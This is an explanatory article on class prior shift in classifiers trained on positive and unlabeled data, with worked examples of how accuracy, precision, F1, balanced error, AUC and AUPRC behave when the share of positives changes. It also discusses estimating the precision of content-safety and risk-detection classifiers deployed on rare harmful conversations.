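# Class prior shift: how a changed share of positives harms classifiers trained on positive and unlabeled data, and which metrics withstand it

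## Class priors, unlabeled data and the assumption behind class prior shift

Class prior shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in the proportion of positives between the population used to train a classifier and the population to which it is later applied. The distribution of features within each class stays the same. The shift can put the classifier's cut-off in the wrong place and make its measured accuracy out of date. The problem is worse when the training data contain known positives but no known negatives, because the original proportion can't then be found by counting.

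### Scores, priors and posteriors

A binary classifier assigns each item to one of two classes, positive or negative, using measured features x. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) uses the example of a table of patients, with age, fatigue, blurred vision and a family history of diabetes as features. Most classifiers compute a score g(x), which should be higher for positives, and label the item positive if the score exceeds a threshold t. Adding the same constant to every score and to the threshold doesn't change any decision, so many papers set the threshold to 0 and classify items by the sign of the score, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) do in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*.

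The class prior, π, is the proportion of positives in a population. Write p+(x) for the distribution of features among positives and p−(x) for the distribution among negatives; these are the class-conditional distributions. The population as a whole is a mixture of the two:

p(x) = π·p+(x) + (1 − π)·p−(x)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability that an item with features x is positive:

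P(positive given x) = π·p+(x) / p(x)

The density ratio p+(x)/p(x) is how many times as common x is among positives as in the whole population. If 10% of a population is sick, and a symptom is three times as common among the sick as in the whole population, then a person with that symptom has a 30% chance of being sick.

Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag an item exactly when its posterior is above ½. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with sea snails. For each number of rings on the shell, count the males and the females and guess whichever sex is in the majority; with the book's data that means "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. Bayes' rule puts the same policy in a more useful form. Flag x when

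p+(x) / p−(x) > (1 − π) / π

The likelihood ratio on the left depends only on how the features are distributed within each class. The class prior π appears only on the right, where it sets the threshold that the ratio must reach for a positive prediction. This threshold rises as positives get rarer. A learning algorithm that minimizes mistakes on a training sample will tend to place its cut-off to suit the proportion of positives in that sample, even if it is never given π.

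### What stays fixed and what moves

Let π be the class prior in the training population and π′ the class prior in deployment. In *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026) define class prior shift as the case where π′ differs from π but p+ and p− stay the same. The deployment population then follows π′·p+(x) + (1 − π′)·p−(x).

The standard example of class prior shift is an epidemic. In *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) imagine a model that infers from people's symptoms whether they have an infectious disease. Its developers trained it on records from before the outbreak, but doctors use it during the outbreak, when far more of their patients are infected. Infected people still show the same symptoms at the same rates, so the unaltered model gives them the same distribution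 of scores as before and detects the same fraction of them. The assumption is most plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

Class prior shift occurs, for example, when a larger share of patients have cancer at the hospital using a classifier than at the one that supplied its training data. If the new hospital's scanner instead makes the same tumours look different, p+ itself changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes this as conditional shift, and knowing π′ does not correct for it.

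In a real outbreak, the class prior may not be the only thing that changes. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) studied models that predict a Covid-19 test result from routine blood work at a hospital in Linz, Austria. The share of positive cases rose from about 4.5% (291 of 6,504) in March to October 2020 to about 30% (785 of 2,636) in November and December. That is a large change in the class prior, but the averages and spreads of common blood values among the positive patients also drifted over the year, so p+ changed too. The data also cover only patients the hospital chose to test, many of whom were already suspected of being infected.

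Papers differ in emphasis on how often the assumption holds. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, write that fixed class-conditional distributions are rare in practice, and they build a method that does not assume them. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) is milder. It accepts that several shifts may act at once, but holds that an old model of a disease's symptoms remains usable where only the disease's prevalence has changed. On the Linz evidence, class prior shift is best treated as an idealization that can describe much, but not all, of what happened.

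### Data without known negatives

One can find π in a fully labeled training set by counting, but many datasets are not fully labeled. Positive-unlabeled (PU) data, for example, consist of a sample of known positives and an unlabeled sample that contains both positives and negatives.

Medical records are the obvious source of positive and unlabeled data. They list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but Bekker and Davis point out that a patient without a diagnosis is not necessarily healthy, because some people never go to a doctor and diabetes in particular often goes undiagnosed. In advertising, a click marks an ad as interesting, but the absence of a click shows very little. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives an example from ecology, where records show where observers saw a species. A place with no recorded sighting is unlabeled because the species may well live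 there.

Negatives can be expensive to label, private or, in some fields, impossible to verify. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error*, give the example of searching for genes linked to a disease, where a test can confirm a link but a failed test does not rule one out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, list recommender systems and anomaly detection as other applications of positive-unlabeled learning.

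In the two-sample setting for PU data, researchers collect positives from one source and, independently, an unlabeled sample from the whole population. In the one-sample setting, they collect a single sample and label some of its positives, which affects the share of positives among the remaining items. Most methods for both settings assume that the labeled positives are a random draw from p+. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random" and explain that it fails for medical diagnoses because whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of the symptoms and the person's social and economic position, so the diagnosed are a biased sample of the sick.

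Mielniczuk and colleagues note that PU data do not in general determine the class prior π, even when the labeled positives are representative of all positives and the data are unlimited. Suppose a fifth of the unlabeled sample looks just like the known positives. Those items may all be positives, or some may be negatives that look the same, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Choosing between them requires an extra assumption about the negatives.

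Unlabeled-unlabeled (UU) data go a step further and drop the known positives. There are two unmarked samples, with different shares of positives, θ in the first and θ′ in the second, where θ is the larger:

first sample: θ·p+(x) + (1 − θ)·p−(x)

second sample: θ′·p+(x) + (1 − θ′)·p−(x)

*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses this set-up, with the same p+ and p− in both samples and in the population where the classifier will be used. Such data arise when no one can reliably label individual items but two sources clearly differ in their share of positives. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) works with two collections of text, one with a higher share of positives than the other. Kumagai and colleagues mention network security, where an unreliable labeling process sorts activity into "malicious" and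 "normal" groups, each containing some of the other kind.

The UU formulation is convenient because it includes the other kinds of data as special cases. With θ = 1 and θ′ = 0, the two samples are clean positives and clean negatives, as in ordinary supervised learning. With θ = 1 and θ′ = π, they are two-sample PU data. Values strictly between 0 and 1 amount to noisy labels. The closer θ and θ′ are, the less the two samples differ and the harder it is to learn from them.

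### Measures of performance

A classifier with a fixed threshold has four possible outcomes for each item: a flagged positive (true positive, TP), a missed positive (false negative, FN), a flagged negative (false positive, FP) or an unflagged negative (true negative, TN). The first two formulas below calculate rates from the counts of these outcomes. The rest use those two rates and π, the class prior of the population under test.

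| Measure | What it is | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), also called recall | share of positives flagged | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of negatives flagged | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Accuracy | share of all items classified correctly | π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR) |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are positive | π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR) |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR·(1 − π)/π) |
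| Balanced error rate (BER) | average of the error rates on positives and on negatives | ½·((1 − TPR) + FPR) |
| AUC | chance that a random positive outscores a random negative | P(g(X+) > g(X−)) + ½·P(g(X+) = g(X−)) |

In the last row, X+ is a random positive, X− is an independent random negative, and ties count half. Prati and de Faria (2026) observe in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a change in the class prior can change accuracy, precision and F1 while the classifier stays the same. This is because the formulas for these three metrics include π, while the others do not.

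BER is used because accuracy can be misleading. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama consider a classifier that labels every item positive. If 99% of the items are positive, it is 99% accurate without having learned anything. Its BER is ½, because it misclassifies every negative and no positives. Any classifier that always gives the same answer has a BER of ½, whatever π is. Lu and colleagues prefer to minimize the ordinary error rate. They argue that because BER weights the two classes equally even when one is much more common, optimizing it may mislead unless π is near ½. When π is close to 0 or 1, they would rather call the task retrieval or detection. This is a fair objection to minimizing BER, but it has less force against using BER to compare one classifier's performance across populations with different class mixes.

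The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, list as one of AUC's advantages that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. But AUC measures only how well a classifier orders items, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still have a badly placed threshold.

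### An example with two Gaussians

We can compute all of this in a one-dimensional example. Positives follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, written N(+1,1), and negatives follow N(−1,1). The score is the input x itself. The two curves overlap around 0, so no threshold separates the classes perfectly.

The error-minimizing cut-off comes from the likelihood ratio. The normalizing constants cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

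ln(p+(x) / p−(x)) = −½(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)² = 2x

The rule is to flag x when this exceeds ln((1 − π)/π), that is, when

x > ½·ln((1 − π)/π)

When positives and negatives are equally common, the cut-off is 0, midway between the two means. It moves right when positives are the minority and left when they are the majority. The posterior probability that an item at x is positive is 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)·e^(−2x)). The two bell curves have the same height at x = 0, so an item there carries no evidence about its class, and its posterior is π.

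The AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than an independent random negative. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves the general formula, Φ(*a*/√2) for two unit-variance normals whose means differ by *a*. Gneiting and Vogel propose calling an AUC between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong".

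At a cut-off t the true positive rate is Φ(1 − t) and the false positive rate is Φ(−1 − t), which gives

BER(t) = ½·(Φ(t − 1) + Φ(−1 − t))

The slope of this function at t is half the height of the positives' curve minus half the height of the negatives' curve. It is negative to the left of 0 and positive to the right, so the BER is lowest at t = 0, where the two curves cross. There the classifier labels 84.1% of positives and 15.9% of negatives as positive, which gives a BER of Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159. Since π does not enter the calculation, 0 is the best cut-off for BER for every π, but it is the best cut-off for accuracy only when π = ½.

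## One fixed detector at four shares of positives: accuracy, F1, balanced error and AUC

Suppose a detector flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. Class prior shift leaves both rates unchanged. The table shows the detector's results, with its threshold fixed, on four populations that differ only in their share of positives.

| Share of positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | BER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
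| 50% | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.945 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.950 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

The AUC column is for a detector that outputs only yes or no, so two items with the same output tie. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.90 × 0.95 + ½ × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.925, which equals 1 − BER. A detector with graded scores would usually have a somewhat higher AUC, but that AUC would also be the same in every row.

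When the detector moves from a balanced test sample to a deployment where one item in a thousand is positive, its precision falls from 95% to below 2%, and F1 falls too, but accuracy rises slightly. Anyone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved.

Two useless detectors serve as baselines for these numbers. One never fires, so its accuracy is the share of negatives, which is 50% in the first population and 99.9% in the last. Below about 5.3% positives, it has a higher accuracy than the real detector. The other always fires, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of positives, π. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.667 in the balanced population and 0.002 at 0.1% positives. Above about 89.5% positives, it has a higher F1 than the real detector. Both useless detectors have a BER of 0.5 and an AUC of 0.5 at every share of positives.

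### Where the class prior enters

Precision is easiest to follow as odds. Among N items there are πN·TPR correct flags and (1 − π)N·FPR false ones, so

correct flags : false flags = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The last factor depends only on the detector, and here it is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The factor before it depends on the share of positives in the population. With the same detector, the odds that a flag is correct are therefore 18 to 1 at 50% positives, 18 to 9 at 10%, 18 to 99 at 1%, and 18 to 999 at 0.1%.

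F1 has the same dependence because it combines false alarms, which come from the negatives, with hits and misses, which come from the positives. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on positives (0.90) and negatives (0.95), weighted by π and 1 − π. It hardly changes in the table only because those two rates are close. For a detector that flags 60% of positives and 1% of negatives, accuracy would rise from 0.795 at 50% positives to 0.990 at 0.1%.

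BER sets both weights to ½ instead, so it equals the ordinary error rate the detector would have in a balanced population. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that when π = ½, minimizing BER is the same problem as minimizing the ordinary error rate.

AUC does not depend on the class prior, because the prior determines how many positives and negatives a population contains but not what a random member of either class looks like. Suppose someone adds nine copies of every negative to a test set. The number of positive–negative pairs goes up tenfold, and so does the number of pairs in the right order, so the AUC stays where it was. The number of false alarms also goes up tenfold while the number of hits does not, so precision drops. (The fixed weighting of the classes is also part of the reason for training on BER or AUC when labels are contaminated.)

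The invariance holds for a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold. If an operator moves the threshold to suit the new population, BER changes.

A change in the class prior can also reverse the ranking of two detectors by F1. A stricter detector that flags 70% of positives and 1% of negatives has a lower F1 than the detector in the table at 50% positives (0.819 against 0.923), but a higher one at 1% positives (0.520 against 0.263). Their F1 scores are equal at about 11.5% positives.

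Something similar happened in an evaluation of safety classifiers, which detect harmful content in conversations with AI assistants. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier with six others on public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with their definition of harm. The best general-purpose reasoning model had a slightly higher mean F1 than theirs. They then balanced each benchmark by repeating randomly chosen items from its smaller class, which should leave true and false positive rates roughly unchanged. On the balanced versions, their classifier had the highest mean F1. Which classifier has the best F1 can therefore depend on the share of positives, so a claim of "best F1" means little unless that share is reported.

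### The false alarms that BER and AUC leave out

So far BER and AUC look like the better measures. A serious objection is that they stay constant because they leave out the share of positives, which affects how many errors the operator has to deal with.

Among a million items with 0.1% positives, the detector finds 900 of the 1,000 positives and raises 49,950 false alarms, so a reviewer must check about 56 flags for each positive it finds. In the balanced population, about 19 flags in 20 were correct, yet BER is 0.075 and AUC is 0.925 in both cases. Neither measure reflects the added workload, because both use the rate of false alarms among negatives rather than their number.

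BER also fixes how much a missed positive counts relative to a false alarm. At 0.1% positives there are 999 negatives for every positive, so one miss adds as much to BER as 999 false alarms. Per million items, the stricter detector from the comparison above would miss 200 more positives and raise 39,960 fewer false alarms, or about 200 fewer for each extra miss. The original detector has the lower BER, 0.075 against 0.155, but it is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than about 200 false alarms. That may well be the case for suicide risk but is unlikely for spam.

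The share of positives in the table's bottom row is realistic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Estimates this small depend heavily on the detector's error rates, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

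For half of all flags to be correct, the odds formula requires a false positive rate of TPR × π/(1 − π). With a TPR of 90%, that rate is 0.09% when 0.1% of cases are positive, about 1/55 of the rate in the table. It is 0.009% when one case in 10,000 is positive.

The true positive rate at a fixed limit on false positives is closer to the operator's concern. It doesn't depend on π either, but it measures the ROC curve at a false positive rate the operator can accept. Ovalle and colleagues tested seven other models on their own benchmark, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had an F1 of 88.5% on user requests, close to their classifier's 88.8%. When they set each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%. They attribute the gap to reasoning models' scores bunching near 0 and 1, so that raising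 the threshold far enough to meet the limit loses many true detections.

Even so, a 5% limit on the false positive rate is loose if harm is rare. The detector in the table has the same rate. At that limit, with 0.1% positives, the better of these two classifiers would produce 786 hits and 49,950 false alarms per million requests. Ovalle and colleagues sensibly advise users to choose thresholds on a labeled sample of their own conversations.

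### The dispute over precision-recall curves

When positives are rare, many researchers replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. They summarize it with the area under the curve, AUPRC. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) argues for the precision-recall curve on practical grounds. Someone with limited time to deal with a system's flags wants to know how likely a flag is to be correct, and they can't learn that from the ROC curve alone.

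A precision-recall curve depends on both the classifier and the share of positives in the test population. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives how the curve changes with that share. Each level of recall corresponds to one threshold, and so to one false positive rate, but the precision at that recall changes with the ratio of positives to negatives in the test set, as in the odds formula. For the two-Gaussian example, numerical integration gives an AUPRC of about 0.92 at 50% positives, 0.67 at 10%, 0.27 at 1% and 0.06 at 0.1%, while the AUC stays at 0.921. AUPRCs from populations with different shares of positives therefore can't be compared directly.

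McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, attack the common claim that AUPRC is the better way to compare models when positives are rare. Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages over the same set of thresholds. Let t be the score of a random positive. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

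The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, because (1 − π)·FPR(t)/P(score > t) is the share of flags at threshold t that are false, or 1 minus precision. The denominator is the share of all items that the model flags at t. It is small when t is high, so a given false positive rate counts for more at high thresholds, whereas AUC weights every threshold in the average equally.

AUC and AUPRC differ in how much they improve when a ranking mistake is fixed. In a test set with one positive and many negatives, ranked by score, moving the positive from second place to first raises AUPRC from 0.5 to 1. Moving it from 100th place to 99th raises AUPRC only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. AUC rises by the same amount in both cases. More generally, McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping a positive with a negative ranked just above it improves AUC equally wherever the pair is ranked, but improves AUPRC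 more the higher the pair is.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUC and AUPRC depends on where in the ranking mistakes do harm, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC for a laboratory that can afford to test only the most promising molecules, because false positives at the top of the ranking matter most there. They recommend AUC for early cancer screening, where the harmful errors are low scores for sick people, and for comparing models when nobody yet knows how the models will be used.

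They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can unfairly favor improvements for a group with more positives, because that group tends to fill the top of the ranking. In simulations with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, selecting by AUPRC mostly helped the first group, and under one procedure it made the ranking within the second group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives and leaned the predicted way where the shares differed more. The theorem behind this also assumes perfectly calibrated scores for the group with fewer positives, so the practical size of the effect is still uncertain.

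They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim they reject. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues make the stronger case about comparing models. They grant that AUC can look misleadingly high when positives are rare, but reply that the height of a score doesn't matter when picking the better of two models. It does matter when deciding whether to deploy that model, since a reviewer could still have 49,950 false alarms to read. Neither AUC nor the area under the precision-recall curve is much help with that decision, which requires the precision at the threshold in use and at the expected share of positives.

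### Recomputing precision at a stated prior

That precision can be calculated from a test set with quite a different share of positives. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), estimate the true and false positive rates from whatever test set is available, then replace π with the deployment prior π′ in the formula for precision. They suggest plotting the result against π′ on a logarithmic axis. For their hypothetical classifier, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.001, precision is 0.998 at 50% positives, 0.86 at 1%, 0.38 at 0.1% and 0.06 at 0.01%.

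They also argue that the share of positives in a test set often shouldn't match the real-world share. At a share of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 items contains one positive on average, far too few to estimate recall. It is better to collect plenty of positives and then adjust the metrics to the real share.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does the same correction on the counts. To restate a result from prior π at a reference prior π₀, multiply the number of false positives by

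π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

and leave the true positives alone. Suppose the detector from the table produces 450 hits and 25 false alarms on a balanced test set of 1,000. To restate this at 0.1%, multiply the 25 by 999, which gives 24,975. Precision is then 450/25,425, or 0.018, the same as in the bottom row. F1 can be restated in the same way. If everyone uses one reference prior, precision and F1 become comparable across datasets and time periods.

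The multiplier is also the method's weakness, since it magnifies any error in the false positive rate by the same factor. The method requires labeled negatives as well, so a test set without them can't supply the correction directly.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how much this uncertainty matters. A software company commissioned the study, which tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. The test set had 2,332 synthetic messages, 51% of them harmful. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), the service did about as well as the detector in the table, with a recall of 92.5%, a false positive rate of 4.3%, a precision of 95.7% and an F1 of 0.941. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 18%.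 Allowing for sampling error in both rates, Tuzhykov gives a cautious lower bound of 8.3%.

The service raised no false alarms for payment fraud, so the simple estimate of its precision is 100% at any prior. But that test had only a little over a hundred harmless messages, and its result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3.2%. If 1% of messages are harmful, the lower bound on precision is 19.5%. Tuzhykov assumed the 1% and did not measure it on any platform. The harmless messages were deliberately hard, with many on the same topics as the harmful ones, so false positives may be less frequent in ordinary use.

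### From the test set to real traffic

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the worrying ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% correctly overall.

The class prior of the test set can be calculated from those three figures. All the errors were missed positives, so the 5.2% of positives that the detector missed make up 3.8% of the whole set. That gives π ≈ 0.038/0.052 ≈ 0.73, so nearly three quarters of the test prompts were positives. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations in real use as rare, but doesn't give a number.

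A test set like that contains few negatives, so it gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Even 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 1%. If 0.1% of real conversations were worrying, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about 9% of flags were correct. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. Anthropic says it still performed well overall, and a second step that summarized several flagged conversations together identified the news discussions as harmless. Class prior shift doesn't fully explain these false alarms, because real conversations about current events differed from the harmless prompts in the test set, so p− had changed as well.

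*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured share of positives in deployment for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. They used a language model as a judge to find conversations that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians who couldn't see the judge's output then labeled 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real ones. Six were positive, or 1.0%. The judge flagged all six and five of the other 594.

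The judge's false positive rate was thus only 0.8%, but its precision was 6/11, or 54.5%, and its F1 was 0.71. On a half-positive test set, the same true and false positive rates would give a precision of 99% and an F1 above 0.99. The judge's accuracy on the real sample was 99.2%, while flagging nothing would have scored 99.0%.

BER is 0.004, but this estimate is based on only six positives. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%, and a recall of 54% would put BER at about 0.23. BER stays the same in expectation when positives become rare, but an estimate from a random sample of a given size becomes much less precise.

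Stamatis and colleagues say they accepted modest precision deliberately, because clinicians check the flags and a missed case is worse than a wasted review. In September 2025 they ran the judge four times on each of 10,000 conversations and flagged a conversation if any run did. After setting aside those that a separate safety classifier had already caught, they sent 276 to clinicians, who found no sign of risk in 231. The clinicians could not keep up with that many false alarms. For the December batch of another 10,000, the team required at least three of the four runs to agree, and the number for review fell to 68, of which 33 were false alarms.

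## A classifier trained at 70% positives and used at 30%

When the class prior changes, a classifier that was the best possible for its training population may no longer be the best one available. In the two-Gaussian example, where positives follow N(+1,1) and negatives N(−1,1), the error-minimizing cut-off for π = 0.7 is ½·ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.42. With that cut-off the classifier misses 7.73% of positives and flags 28.22% of negatives, so its error rate is

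0.7 × 0.0773 + 0.3 × 0.2822 = 0.139

In a population with π′ = 0.3 the two rates stay the same but swap weights:

0.3 × 0.0773 + 0.7 × 0.2822 = 0.221

The task is no harder than before, since a cut-off of +0.42 would bring the error rate back to 13.9%. Per 1,000 items, the old cut-off produces 23 misses and 198 false alarms, while the new one produces 85 misses and 54 false alarms. The old cut-off has a BER of 0.180 in both populations, so BER does not show the rise in errors.

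Methods that learn from positive and unlabeled data depend explicitly on the training prior π, because π is an input to training.

### Training without negatives

A training algorithm searches for the classifier with the lowest risk, which is the average loss per item. The loss ℓ(z) is small when z is large, where z = g(x) for a positive and z = −g(x) for a negative. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Most algorithms instead minimize a smooth surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), because tiny adjustments to a model usually leave the number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show which adjustments would improve the model.

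Write E+, E− and Eu for averages over the positives, the negatives and the unlabeled population. The risk is then

R(g) = π·E+[ℓ(g(x))] + (1 − π)·E−[ℓ(−g(x))]

The second term seems to require negatives. But the unlabeled population is a mixture of positives and negatives in known proportions, so

(1 − π)·E−[ℓ(−g(x))] = Eu[ℓ(−g(x))] − π·E+[ℓ(−g(x))]

In other words, treat every unlabeled item as a negative, add up the loss, and subtract the part that comes from the hidden positives. The known positives show how large that part is. Substituting gives

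R(g) = π·E+[ℓ(g(x))] + Eu[ℓ(−g(x))] − π·E+[ℓ(−g(x))]

Every average on the right is over positives or unlabeled items. Replacing each with a sample average gives the unbiased PU risk estimator, which is correct on average for any fixed classifier. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama developed it in 2014 and 2015.

In the Gaussian example, with errors as the loss, the subtraction gives the error rate without any labeled negatives. At π = 0.7, the cut-off of −0.42 flags 92.3% of known positives and 73.1% of unlabeled items. Missed positives therefore make up 0.7 × 0.077 = 0.054 of the population, and false alarms make up 0.731 − 0.7 × 0.923 = 0.085. The total is 0.139, the same as before.

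PU data can even be better than a small labeled set. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, give a condition under which PU training is likely to beat ordinary training, provided the model is not too flexible:

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

Here n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positives, unlabeled items and negatives. With π = 0.5, 1,000 positives and 60,000 unlabeled items, the condition holds if the alternative set has fewer than about 630 negatives.

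### Negative risk and its correction

The restriction on flexibility matters because a flexible model can make the estimated risk negative, although the true risk can't be. This can happen because the estimate subtracts an average over one finite sample from an average over another. Suppose a neural network memorizes the labeled positives and flags only those. It makes no errors on the labeled positives, so the first term is 0. It flags none of the unlabeled items, so the second is also 0. The third term is −π. At π = 0.7, the estimated error rate is therefore −70%, while the true error rate on new data is 70%, because the network misses every new positive. With an unbounded surrogate loss, the estimate can fall without limit as the network's scores for the memorized positives rise.

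Kiryo and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The training risk kept falling and went below zero. On test data, the network started out better than one trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives but ended up worse.

Their correction replaces the estimated loss on negatives with zero whenever it is negative:

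π·E+[ℓ(g(x))] + max{0, Eu[ℓ(−g(x))] − π·E+[ℓ(−g(x))]}

This alone would still give the memorizing network a perfect score of 0, so the training procedure also checks the second part on each small batch of data. When that part is negative, the procedure adjusts the network to raise it, which undoes some of the memorizing. The corrected estimator is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

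The resulting method, non-negative PU learning (nnPU), had the lowest test risk of the three on the digits. In larger experiments with 1,000 positives, it beat ordinary training with a few hundred negatives on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. Researchers still build on it; *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, adapts the non-negative estimator to data where one class is much larger than the other. A 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues found that no PU algorithm was best on every dataset and metric, and that some early, simple methods still did well.

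### Two jobs for one prior

In the PU risk, the class prior sets how much missed positives count relative to false alarms, which should depend on the population where the classifier will be used. It also sets how much to subtract for hidden positives, which depends on the unlabeled training sample. The standard method uses one number for both, so it assumes that the prior is the same in both populations (π′ = π). Mielniczuk and colleagues note that most existing methods make this assumption.

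In 2018 Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama separated the two. The risk in a deployment population with prior π′ is

R′(g) = π′·E+[ℓ(g(x))] + (1 − π′)/(1 − π) × (Eu[ℓ(−g(x))] − π·E+[ℓ(−g(x))])

The training prior π stays inside the parentheses, where it describes the unlabeled sample, and π′ sets the weights. When the share of positives falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the factor in front of the parentheses is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, which also magnifies any sampling error in the subtraction.

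A fall in the share of positives also makes the optimization less reliable. With a linear model and a suitable loss, the new risk is guaranteed to be convex only when π′ is at least π. Convexity prevents an optimizer from getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. The formula also requires both priors, which Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama take as given. They point out that nobody can estimate π′ without data from deployment.

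### Moving the threshold instead

If the classifier outputs posterior probabilities, one can correct it without any retraining. The odds that an item is positive are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

training odds = π/(1 − π) × p+(x)/p−(x)

deployment odds = π′/(1 − π′) × p+(x)/p−(x)

The likelihood ratio is the same in both. The best rule in deployment is to flag x when the deployment odds exceed 1, which happens when the training odds exceed π(1 − π′) / ((1 − π)π′). Converted from odds to a probability, the threshold for the training posterior is

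π(1 − π′) / (π(1 − π′) + (1 − π)π′)

For π = 0.7 and π′ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845, so an item needs a training posterior above 84.5% to be more likely positive than negative in the new population. In the Gaussian example, the posterior reaches 0.845 at x ≈ 0.42, and using this cut-off restores the 13.9% error rate.

Mielniczuk and colleagues mistakenly print this threshold with (1 − π)π′ in the numerator. Their version would give 0.155 here and move the cut-off in the wrong direction, to about −1.27. The error rate would be 42.8%, compared with 30% for a classifier that never flags anything. The mistake doesn't affect their main result, a method for estimating π′.

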